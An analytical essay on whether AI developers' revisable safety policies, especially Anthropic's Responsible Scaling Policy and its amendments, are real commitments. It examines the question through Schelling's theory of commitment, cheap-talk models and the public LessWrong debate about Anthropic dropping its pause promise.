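# Safety promises that AI developers can revise, and Schelling's account of commitment

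## Published safety policies and who can change them

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, or AI research that runs faster than people can oversee it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Competitors followed with their own, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with a published framework. The number is probably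 higher now, because California law has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026.

AI developers write their own safety policies and keep the right to change them. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people commit themselves by giving up freedom of choice. If he is right, a safety promise that a developer can rewrite at will may commit it to very little.

The original RSP rested on if-then commitments, which were promises that if a model reached a stated capability, stated safeguards would be in place or work would stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the 2023 text as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. One trigger was a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own, meaning roughly that it could copy itself to new machines and keep running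 without human help. Anthropic then had to apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of measures against theft and misuse of the model. For a model on general release, these included intensive red-teaming, in which testers try hard to get dangerous help out of the model.

This commitment lasted thirteen months. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint", which calls for more evaluation and faster preparation but no longer for the ASL-3 standard. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had come to believe that the capabilities it first described did not require that standard. It may well have been right, but anyone outside the company who had relied on the 2023 wording had no say in the change.

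The promises in the current text vary greatly in strength. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. It describes the goals in its companion Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It recommends the safeguards that it thinks the whole industry needs, but declines to promise that it will follow them if other developers do not.

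The if-then form survives mainly in an appendix, where the promise depends on competitors. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A condition like this is an escape clause, which readers can see when the promise is made, unlike a later amendment. Until version 3.0, in February 2026, the corresponding promise held whatever competitors did.

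### The amendment clause

A framework's amendment clause sets out who may change it, how, and when the change must become public. The clause in version 3.4 of the RSP, effective 8 July 2026, is three sentences long. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, which are then "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". The LTBT, or Long-Term Benefit Trust, is a body Anthropic set up to help choose its directors. Anthropic must publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date", record the differences in the changelog, and keep the current version on its website.

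Everyone with a part in this procedure belongs to the company or to a body the company created. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The chief executive also sits on the Board that approves them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on what the existing wording means. The policy requires only consultation with the LTBT on changes, although it gives the trust a veto over some other decisions. Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose external reviewers. It also needs explicit approval from both the Board and the trust for any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create. On the plain wording of the clause, Anthropic would only have to consult the trust before deleting those vetoes from the policy.

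The trust has indirect power over the Board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public sale of shares, describes a structure in which the LTBT can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Trustees who disliked an amendment could in principle replace the directors who had voted for it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. The people the policy is meant to protect have no vote in such a dispute. The clause also sets no notice period and doesn't require Anthropic to give reasons for an amendment, though the company usually has.

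Version 3.4 of the RSP was the ninth in under three years and the latest known at the start of December 2026. In an amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was considering a revision of the RSP to keep the development of frontier models under human control, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. In a second amendment eight days later, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had met the RSP's threshold for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of research. It based this judgment on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic had revised the definition of that threshold in April and again in July. An amendment can therefore change the condition in an if-then commitment as easily as the promised response. The revision under consideration sounds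 as if it would tighten the policy, and Anthropic still found in November that it had met the threshold it redefined in July.

Anthropic can revise some of its promises with even less procedure. The Roadmap is "subject to change", and the RSP does not specify who must approve changes to the Roadmap. Anthropic does promise to try to avoid lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it. It also keeps old goals on view. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the February 2026 wording of a goal on finding weaknesses in Anthropic's own safeguards, with a target date of 1 January 2027 and a note that the company finished the work on 6 October 2026. Promises made in essays are looser still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes several new safety measures at Anthropic, which he leads, as voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over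 time". Until it does, Anthropic could drop one of them without a Board vote or a changelog entry.

### Cheap talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, binds no one and cannot be checked when it is made. *Cheap Talk* (1996), a survey for non-specialists by Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, uses the term in roughly this sense. The formal theory goes back to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender who knows something the receiver does not chooses a message, and the receiver hears it and acts. The message affects their payoffs only through that action.

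In a standard version, the hidden fact is a number *m*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to take an action equal to *m*. The sender wants the action to equal *m* + *b*, where *b* measures how far their interests diverge. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they want. The receiver can't trust an exact report, because a sender who expected to be believed would add *b* to the true figure. But the sender can credibly report a range. If *b* = 0.1, the sender can report whether *m* is below or above 0.3, and the receiver then chooses the middle of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Senders who see a lower number therefore prefer 0.15 and those who see a higher one prefer 0.65, so nobody gains by lying.

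In general, the most precise report possible in equilibrium divides the range into *N* intervals, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The report can become more precise as the two parties' interests converge, and it conveys no information once *b* reaches one quarter. There is also always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, however close their interests are.

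So a safety policy can be cheap talk and still carry information. How much it carries depends largely on how far the developer's interests diverge from those of its audience.

Crawford and Sobel's sender reports a fact, whereas a promise is about what the speaker will do. Farrell and Rabin test promises differently, by asking whether the statement is self-committing, meaning that the speaker does best by carrying it out once the listener believes it. If two friends lose each other in a railway station and one writes that she will wait under the clock, her promise is self-committing, because once her friend believes her, she does best to wait there. A developer's promise to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready may not be self-committing, because the developer may still earn more by releasing early even if customers, staff and legislators all believe the promise.

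A statement can be free to make, unenforced, or revisable by its maker. These are separate properties, though people often conflate them when they dismiss statements as "mere words". A witness pays nothing to give sworn testimony, but a court can punish a false statement. No court will enforce a promise to help a friend move house, yet only the friend can release the person who made it. A bank can lower the variable rate on a savings account whenever its terms allow, but it owes depositors the posted rate until it does. The bank has made an enforceable promise that is also a revisable promise, meaning one that its maker can change or withdraw without the consent of those who received it.

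Publishing the RSP takes few resources, but following it requires staff and time and may reduce revenue. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a "voluntary framework" when announcing version 3.0, though the company has some internal means of enforcing it. Employees can report violations anonymously and choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the Board receives a quarterly account of the reports. Outsiders can check some parts of the policy, such as whether a Risk Report came out on time, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the safeguards work as described.

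The answer is a clear yes only on whether the policy can be revised, and the economists' definition of cheap talk does not mention revisability. Anthropic's ability to amend the policy makes it cheap talk only if a party that can amend a promise is never really bound by it, which is the point in dispute.

### Breaking a promise and amending it

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model above a certain capability until a particular safeguard is ready, and it now has such a model but not the safeguard. It can break its promise and release the model. Or its board can approve a new version of the policy without the requirement, and the developer can publish that version and then release the model, all on the same day, without breaking any promise then in force. Anthropic's amendment clause would permit this, because it allows a new version to be published on the day it takes effect.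 In both cases, the public is exposed to the same model on the same day, without the safeguard.

In 2024, Anthropic both breached its RSP by missing an evaluation deadline and revised the policy to allow more time. Version 1.0 called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in the policy's online change log that its latest round had finished three days late. Version 2.0, which took effect that month, extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one led to rushed and lower-quality testing. A round completed on the same schedule would have complied with version 2.0.

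The same review found a less clear case. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without first amending the policy, as one reading of an ambiguous passage required. Version 2.0 removed the ambiguity. The company judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk, which is easy to believe of a three-day delay.

Breaking a policy and amending it have different consequences, even when the developer does the same thing. Anthropic was three days late without anyone having to decide on it, but to amend the interval, the company had to get new wording approved and publish it where critics could read it. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the delay if Anthropic had not disclosed it. Secrecy also makes a moral difference, because a developer that quietly breaks its word deceives people about what it is doing now, which it would not do by amending the policy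 openly.

In other respects, amendment is more serious. Employees can report a breach, the Board learns of it, and the old wording still applies to the next model. Once the promise is amended, the same conduct is no longer a violation, so there is nothing to report. An amendment also has a longer effect. The 2024 breach added three days once, while the amendment allowed three extra months in every later round. In either case, an engineer who took a job because of the old wording, or a legislator who held off regulating because of it, loses what they had counted on.

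The question is whether a public safety promise constrains a developer that can rewrite it at any time. One view is that it doesn't, because a developer that wants to do what the promise forbids will amend it first. A second view is that the promise is binding to the extent that revising it is difficult or damaging to the developer. It is therefore more binding if changes must be approved and published, and if the developer would lose allies by weakening it. A third view is that developers should keep the power to amend their promises, because nobody yet knows enough about these systems to write rules that should be permanent, and a company locked into a bad rule could do more harm than one free to correct it.

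## Schelling's account of what makes a commitment hold

The argument that a promise can't constrain a developer that is free to amend it goes back to Schelling's work on bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) considered sales in which a range of prices would leave both sides better off than no deal. Each side would accept a worse price rather than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other, so each has reason to hold out when the other insists on a price. Schelling argued that someone who has lost the ability to give way does well in this situation. The tactics he studied rest on "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) reprints the essay as its second chapter and develops the idea.

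In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a recollection from 1993, Schelling said the idea in the title came to him in graduate school, when he read reviews of an early book on game theory but not the book itself. He then spent five years working on foreign-aid and military negotiations in Europe and Washington, and kept seeing the idea at work there. In *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, Fontaine (2024) traces Schelling's essay on bargaining more to the aid negotiations than to the struggle with the Soviet Union.

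Weakness can be an advantage in bargaining because it is useless to press someone who cannot give way. One of Schelling's examples is a union whose leaders want a wage of $2 and expect the employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade the members that the employer can afford $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who brings back much less is incompetent. The leaders might then lose their positions if they settled for less. The employer faces a strike that the leaders could not prevent, and may decide to pay. The leaders have gained power over the employer by giving up some of their power over the members. But if the employer cannot pay $2, or has committed itself to $1.60, the tactic leads to a strike that neither side wanted.

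### The bet on the house

In Schelling's main example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer gains little by announcing that $16,000 is his final offer. Schelling's answer is that the buyer can make the claim believable by making it true. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and shows the bet to the seller.

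At a price of $16,000, the buyer gains $4,000. At $16,001, he would gain $3,999 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, which is $1,001 worse than walking away. The seller can work this out too, and will accept $16,000 if that is better than keeping the house.

Schelling gave only the $5,000 case, but arithmetic shows how large the forfeit has to be. If the forfeit is *F* and the price *p* is above $16,000, the buyer is left with $20,000 − *p* − *F*, and he will not buy if that is negative. The most the seller can get is therefore $20,000 − *F* or $16,000, whichever is larger.

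| Forfeit | Highest price the buyer will pay | Buyer's gain at that price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $19,000 | $0 |
| $2,500 | $17,500 | $0 |
| $4,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| $5,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 |

Any forfeit of $4,000 or more holds the price at $16,000, and anything above $4,000 only adds a margin of safety. A $1,000 forfeit caps the price at $19,000. If the seller can hold out for the last dollar, this smaller forfeit doesn't help the buyer, because he pays $19,000 for the house and $1,000 to the third party. He spends $20,000 in total, the same as he would have without the forfeit, and the seller receives $1,000 less.

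In the 1960 book, Schelling made a similar point about penalties of limited size. In one of his games, a player can commit himself to a move only by attaching a penalty of more than 2 units to the alternative. With a smaller penalty, his opponent can see that he will choose the alternative anyway, so the penalty is just a loss he would inflict on himself. In another game, one player needs a penalty of at least 3 to make a threat persuasive and the other needs at least 4. If the available penalty lies between 3 and 4, only the first player can make a persuasive threat.

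The bet removes none of the buyer's options. He can still pay $18,000, but he would end up $3,000 worse off than if he had walked away, and he cannot call off the bet. In the essay's words, his incentive "has been voluntarily, conspicuously, and irreversibly changed". Describing commitment only as "restricting one's choices", Fontaine's phrase, is therefore too narrow, even though Schelling's line about sacrificing freedom of choice invites that reading.

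In 1960, Schelling explicitly asked for a broad reading of commitment. He counted driving too fast to stop, which removes an option. But he also counted handing the decision to someone with a motive to carry it out, and simply making it more painful for oneself to back down. In general, he described commitment as a player visibly and irreversibly reducing some of his own payoffs. He described a standard commitment as a final offer that carries an extreme penalty if the buyer should "amend the offer".

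So a person can commit himself, in Schelling's sense, to an offer he can still amend. The penalty for amending it must outweigh the benefit, and the penalty must be outside his control. If the buyer could cancel the bet whenever he liked, the seller would ignore it.

### Release, delay and reputation

The seller can get around the bet by paying the third party to release the buyer. The third party collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, so the seller can offer a modest sum for the release and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. If the third party agrees, the buyer is again free to pay more. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to someone who, with luck, is harder to reach or has less reason to concede. The buyer could make release more expensive by betting with many people. Schelling also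 imagined institutions that would hold such contracts as a business and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

Other commitment devices rely on time instead of money. Suppose a board of directors authorizes an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for several months. If the agent cannot exceed that limit and the seller knows all this, the agent has a firm position. The same is true of American negotiators when a law limits what they can concede and Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change it.

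In both cases, someone can still change the position later. The board can raise its limit at the next meeting, and Congress can amend the law when it returns. The commitment works because the sale or the talks will be over by then. If the board next meets in three months, its agent has a firm position in a sale that must close this week, but not in one that can wait for the meeting. If the agent could phone the board before the sale closed, his position would not be firm even this week.

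Schelling returned to delay in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), his lectures on how people try to control their own later behaviour. He pointed out that legislatures guard against impulsive decisions by requiring two readings of a bill, public notice, and an interval between announcing an intention and acting on it. He thought such rules mainly stop an impulse that fades before the waiting period ends. They would do much less to stop someone who still wants the same thing a month later.

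A buyer can commit himself by staking his reputation instead of signing a contract. Schelling thought that a buyer's loud declaration that he would pay no more than $16,000 might be enough, if paying more would bring him an intolerable loss of prestige and people would be sure to find out. He can't pledge his reputation if his first offer or the final price stays secret, or if nobody can observe the outcome, so the other side may try to exclude the public from the negotiation.

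The pledge is also stronger when a concession would do more harm in future negotiations. A union that bargains with many employers can point to all the other talks in which a concession would hurt it, while an employer with one plant and one union cannot. Future talks with the same party can also strengthen the pledge, if a concession today would change what that party expects next time.

Schelling borrowed an image for this kind of protection from the journalist Walter Lippmann. A plate-glass window helps to protect a jewellery store because, although anyone can break it, nobody can do so without causing an uproar. In the essay, the window illustrates a small force of troops stationed where it could not escape. An attacker could defeat the troops, but the country that sent them would then find it very hard to stay out of the fight. The window is also a useful comparison for a promise that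 its maker can abandon, but not without being noticed. How well such a promise works depends on whether anyone responds when its maker abandons it.

### Loopholes and excuses

A commitment is weaker if the person who makes it also decides when it applies. Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgment in carrying it out, and to tie the threat to visible acts instead of intentions. He gave the example of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War. In 1950, the agency that ran it announced that it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to the others. But it had not yet set the base amounts, which would depend partly on judgment. Nobody could have checked afterwards whether the agency had raised or lowered a country's aid, so the plan was hard to believe.

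This advice applies only partly to promises. Once a threat has failed to deter, neither side wants it carried out, so both may welcome a loophole. When a promise falls due, the recipient usually wants it kept and will dispute a reading of the terms that lets the other side out of it. Disputing it helps only if the recipient can see what is happening and do something about it.

Someone who backs down from a commitment makes a concession and leads people to doubt their next commitment. Schelling noted that such a person needs an excuse, ideally a new interpretation of the original commitment that allows backing down. He called this casuistry. It works only if it persuades the other side, which may be glad to help find the excuse. For example, if a union has demanded raises in line with "productivity", the employer can point out that the word is ambiguous, so that the union can settle for less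 without seeming to abandon its principle.

The parties can also change the subject of the promise. If a union has publicly insisted on a certain wage, the employer can offer fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the union gave way. Schelling added that having such a way out weakens the commitment from the start. He did not say how to distinguish an excuse from an honest correction, and the two can look alike to outsiders.

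A commitment is easier to defend when it rests on a simple principle. Schelling doubted that anyone could seem immovable about a wage of $2.07½, since $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. A principle such as profit sharing that happens to produce $2.07½ is easier to defend. In his 1960 book, he made a related point that more people give up cigarettes altogether than manage to keep to a small daily quota, because after the first exception there is no obvious place to stop.

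Splitting a promise into small steps can make it easier to trust. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the whole million on the other's good faith. If they instead take turns paying $10,000 at a time, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither ever has more than $10,000 at risk. Each also learns from the early payments that the other understands the value of being trusted.

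Threats can also be more credible when they are divided into small steps. A donor country is unlikely to end all aid over a small misuse of funds, but it may well cut the aid slightly each time. Schelling saw that the other side can use small steps too. If the donor's only threat is to end all aid, the recipient can misuse a little at a time without ever giving the donor sufficient cause to do so. By the same reasoning, the maker of a promise might escape it through a series of small amendments if its audience can respond only with something drastic.

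### Promises and who can release them

Schelling treated promises separately from threats and bargaining positions. Corporations have the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other party would have no remedy if the company failed to deliver. Schelling called the right to be sued "the power to accept a commitment".

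A promise therefore needs a different arrangement from the bet on the house. The buyer must make sure that the seller cannot cancel the bet, since the seller would immediately do so. A promise is meant to benefit the person who receives it, so that person should be able to hold the promisor to it. In 1960, Schelling suggested defining a promise as a commitment that the second party can enforce or release as he chooses. He admitted that the definition blurs when people achieve the effect of a promise through an irrevocable act. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness because neither can give the other a promise worth having.

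Sometimes nobody can find a workable arrangement. Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but has no way to make the kidnapper believe him. The best solution Schelling found was for the prisoner to confess to something he could be blackmailed for, or to do such a thing in front of the kidnapper.

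A promise also has to concern something people can check. If a government promises to stimulate exports "as much as possible", nobody can measure its effort, because exports depend on many other things. The parties may have to agree that a specified increase counts as enough. The figure will be somewhat arbitrary, and the government might meet it by luck or miss it despite trying hard, but both sides can see whether it was met.

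In the 1982 lectures, Schelling discussed promises that people make to themselves, which the law will not enforce. A contract needs a second party, who can always release the first. Someone who promises himself never to smoke is both parties, so he can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. Schelling called such a promise a vow, a term he took from the legal scholar Charles Fried.

A revisable promise falls between a contract and a vow. Other people may rely on it, as with a contract, but its maker can release itself, as with a vow. Schelling thought vows could be useful. Churches and fraternal orders support them, and he was impressed by how well bets among friends helped people lose weight or stop smoking. In these cases, the person can break the vow at any time but will have to face the others afterwards.

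A vow also lacks a natural enforcer. An investor who has lent money to a business will pursue the debt unprompted, but if a man vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, nobody else has a reason to check. Schelling considered paying informers to report broken vows, but disliked the idea because it resembled criminal law.

Schelling was also unsure how far people should be able to bind themselves. A man who has arranged to pay a penalty if he smokes may later learn that he is terminally ill, or that he is not susceptible to the hazards of tobacco. Schelling wondered whether anyone could design a way out for such cases that people could not abuse. He offered no design and recommended only cautious experiments, which he thought might take generations to produce a sensible legal philosophy. He thought that even whether enforceable contracts do more good than harm was an empirical question.

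### Sincerity, expectations and relationships

Some commitments hardly need any of these devices. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling noted that nobody doubted Churchill when he said the British would fight on the beaches. People expect a country to defend itself. It is harder to convince an enemy that a country will go to war for someone else, and sincerity isn't enough. In a passage from the same book, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), Schelling observed that nations sometimes make threats sincerely and then change their minds.

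Schelling's later essays put more weight on what other people believe. The philosopher Fileva (2012) reviews his 2006 collection in *T. Shelling. Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*. She explains that commitment, for Schelling, is behaviour meant to influence what others expect one to do. In her example, Fred promises to bring Jane a newspaper so that she won't have to go out, but Jane thinks he is unreliable and goes to buy one herself. Fred then comes home with the newspaper. He has kept his promise, but it failed as a commitment in Schelling's sense because it didn't lead Jane to expect that he would.

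Fileva also points out that the theory leaves out morality. It explains when people have good reason to believe a promise, but not whether the promisor ought to keep it. Someone could accept Schelling's whole account and still hold that a company does wrong when it drops a promise people relied on.

In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the game theorist Roger Myerson argued that saying the state enforces contracts does not explain commitment, because one then has to explain what commits judges and officials to enforcing them. His answer was that people keep commitments when breaking them would damage their relationships with others.

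He illustrated this with two players who each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 30, and if both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets 20 more by being aggressive, whatever the other does, so neither can believe the other's promise to be friendly in the final round.

Myerson then added a second round with different payoffs. Each player gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, but a player who attacks a friendly partner gets only 40, so each does best by matching the other. The players can therefore agree to be friendly in the first round, and then to be friendly in the second if both were friendly in the first and aggressive otherwise. Someone who breaks the agreement in the first round gains 20 in that round and loses 30 in the second. Both players will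 keep it as long as a point in the second round is worth more to them than two thirds of a point in the first.

Each player behaves well because the other would respond to bad behaviour. Neither has given up an option or made a bet, and no court is involved. A promise without legal force could hold in the same way, but this depends on the audience agreeing about what counts as breaking it. Myerson stressed that the terms must be clear enough for others to judge whether someone has complied. If they are vague, the promisor will be tempted to deny that they apply whenever keeping the promise becomes burdensome.

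His historical example is the Athenian attack on the island of Melos in 416 BC. The Melians urged Athens to see its reputation as one for subduing only islands settled by Ionian Greeks, which would have exempted Melos. The Athenians believed that other islands expected them to subdue every island in the Aegean, and would revolt if Melos went free. Either understanding could have lasted if everyone had shared it. People could likewise disagree about a promise with an amendment clause. Some might see a weaker version as a breach, and others as something the promise always allowed. Only those who see it as a breach will punish the promisor for it.

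### Tests for a revisable promise

Schelling did not write a checklist for promises that their makers can change, but these questions follow from his work:

1. When the promisor most wants to amend the promise, will it lose more by amending than it gains? If not, the loss is just the price of changing its mind.
2. Can the promisor cancel or reduce that loss? The bet on the house would be worthless if the buyer could call it off.
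3. Does it take longer to amend the promise than the promisor can afford to wait?
4. Who can release the promisor, and could someone pay, persuade or replace them?
5. Does anyone who can respond to a broken or weakened promise have a reason to do so?
6. Can outsiders see both the exact promise and what the promisor actually does?
7. How much do the terms depend on the promisor's own judgment, and could it pass off a retreat as a new interpretation?
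8. Would people respond to a small change, or only to a large one?

A promise can hold without doing well on every test. The bet on the house works even though it involves no delay, and the absent board works even though it involves no forfeit. But a promise that relies on reputation must pass the sixth test, because people can't react to what they don't see. If the promisor can amend the promise quickly and lose little by doing so, others should expect it to keep the promise only for as long as it would have acted that way anyway.

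## The view that a promise its maker can amend is cheap talk

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of the RSP. Outsiders lost an assurance about the future, though GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and now works on the RSP at Anthropic, defended the change on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers. Many who replied cared more about whether the old version had ever committed Anthropic to anything than about whether the new one was better.

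Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, made the fullest case against the company. He cited a 2023 exchange, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) along with much of the later dispute. Someone had complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that "it seems clear that you just haven't read Anthropic's RSP" and pointed to a sentence in bold type that committed the company to pause whenever its ability to scale up its models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him before they passed the Sirens.

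Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had only been describing the text, which did specify when Anthropic would pause. He had not said that the text would never change. Habryka thought this missed the question of what Anthropic would actually do. In his view, the most important condition for a pause was that Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea, and the policy did not include that condition. If they no longer thought so, they would change the policy. He argued that a company that can change its commitment at any time has not committed itself to pausing.

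He compared the RSP to a website's privacy policy. Suppose a user worries about her private messages, and the site's owner tells her that the policy clearly commits him never to send them to third parties. A week later, the owner uses a clause that lets him amend the policy, then sends all her messages to strangers. She would not be satisfied to hear that his earlier answer had only described the policy as it stood that week.

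Anthropic had encouraged the stronger reading. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from around the time of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, it called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP". In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic writes that it "always intended for our RSP to be a living document". But readers of a living document might expect its author to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the promise that gave them force. The commenter aysja made this objection, and Mowshowitz agreed.

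Mowshowitz concluded that the new RSP contained "no commitments, only statements of intent". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, suggested describing certain actions as ones the company was "committed to under this policy", but Mowshowitz preferred "intending". Thomas conceded that no version of the RSP had been very clear about what a commitment was, and that he and other employees had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

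Mowshowitz writes that the RSP "did not strongly commit Anthropic to anything", but also that Anthropic "importantly broke promises". Both can be true if commitment has Schelling's meaning, because a company can make a real promise without changing its incentives to keep it. The promise may also have come more from employees who spoke as if the policy couldn't be amended than from the policy itself, which always allowed amendments.

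### Earlier warnings

Critics had anticipated the problem, though in 2023 they focused on other weaknesses. Habryka mainly complained then that Anthropic could work through its list of security measures and carry on, so the list was unlikely to cause a pause.

Mowshowitz came closer to the later argument in *On Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a review of the first RSP. The policy required Anthropic to stop training if a model triggered one of its tests, but allowed the company to resume after deciding that the test had been too cautious, writing new tests and updating the policy. Mowshowitz worried about a "takesies-backsies" clause that would make it too easy to dismiss an alarm. He also saw the opposite danger, that people who cannot switch off an alarm will try not to set it off.

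Around the end of 2024, another LessWrong contributor wrote that the RSP required a pause only until Anthropic changed the RSP. This critic did not expect Anthropic to pause and thought it would probably be right not to, given who its competitors were, but objected that Anthropic's language led people, including some of its own staff, to expect that it would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, argues more simply from experience. After the February change, he wrote that whenever an AI company promises to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". He recalled only one partial exception, when the founder of DeepMind turned down higher offers to sell to Google, which had promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky also asked for credit for calling the RSP empty. A sceptical reader searched for a published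 prediction and found none, although Habryka remembered Yudkowsky making one to about thirty people in 2024. Yudkowsky's generalization about AI companies comes from memory, and he did not list the cases he had in mind.

### The argument in steps

These critics mostly wrote short comments, and none of them set out the argument in full. It can be put like this:

1. A promise to pause matters to outsiders when the developer would otherwise prefer to continue.
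2. When that happens, the developer can amend its policy so that it no longer requires a pause.
3. Amending the policy costs the developer less than pausing.
4. The developer does whatever costs it less.
5. Therefore, it will pause only if it would have paused without the promise.
6. Outsiders can work this out, so the promise gives them no new reason to expect a pause.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, stated the first premise well in an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints. He wrote that the point of commitments is that people can "rely on them when the environment is not favourable". Still, a promise to pause could do some good before the environment becomes unfavourable, because a developer that fears having to pause may build its safeguards sooner. The first RSP also called for Anthropic to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have made the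 promise easier to keep.

Anthropic's amendment clause makes the second premise hard to deny. The third is the main point in dispute, because it depends on what a developer loses by publicly going back on its word. The fourth leaves out conscience. Some people keep a promise even when it leaves them worse off, because they think they should, and a company's leaders might do the same. But an outsider who relies on their conscience is trusting the leaders, and would have had some reason to trust them without a written policy.

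Anthropic's change to its security requirement fits the argument closely. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and would pause if they could not achieve it. He thought a company working at Anthropic's speed could not reach that standard, and predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Karnofsky later wrote that he saw no plausible way to reach the standard in time without a pause or near-pause, and that he did not think such a slowdown would be a good idea for Anthropic. In version 3.0, the company turned the standard into an industry-wide recommendation.

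The absence of a pause under Anthropic's RSP is a second piece of evidence for this view, but it does not show that the promise was empty, because a developer that gets its safeguards ready in time never has to pause. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the RSP would at some point force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026, according to Mowshowitz, the market put the chance at about zero.

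### A game of reliance

A small game shows why the developer itself might regret its freedom to amend. First, an outsider, such as an engineer considering a job there or a legislator considering whether to hold off on a new law, decides whether to rely on the developer's promise. If the outsider relies on it, the developer then decides whether to keep it. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result.

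| What happens | Outsider's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider does not rely on the promise | 0 | 1 |
| The outsider relies on it and the developer keeps it | 3 | 2 |
| The outsider relies on it and the developer drops it | −2 | 4 |

Once the outsider has relied on the promise, the developer gets 2 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If the developer can amend its policy without penalty, it will drop the promise. The outsider expects this, so it does not rely on the promise, because doing so would lose it 2 and not doing so gives it 0. The outsider therefore gets 0 and the developer gets 1.

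If the developer could bind itself, the outsider would rely on the promise and both would be better off, with the outsider getting 3 and the developer 2. The developer's freedom to amend therefore leaves it 1 point worse off, even though it would use that freedom if it had the chance. It cannot fix this by insisting that it will keep its word, because a developer that planned to drop the promise would insist just as firmly.

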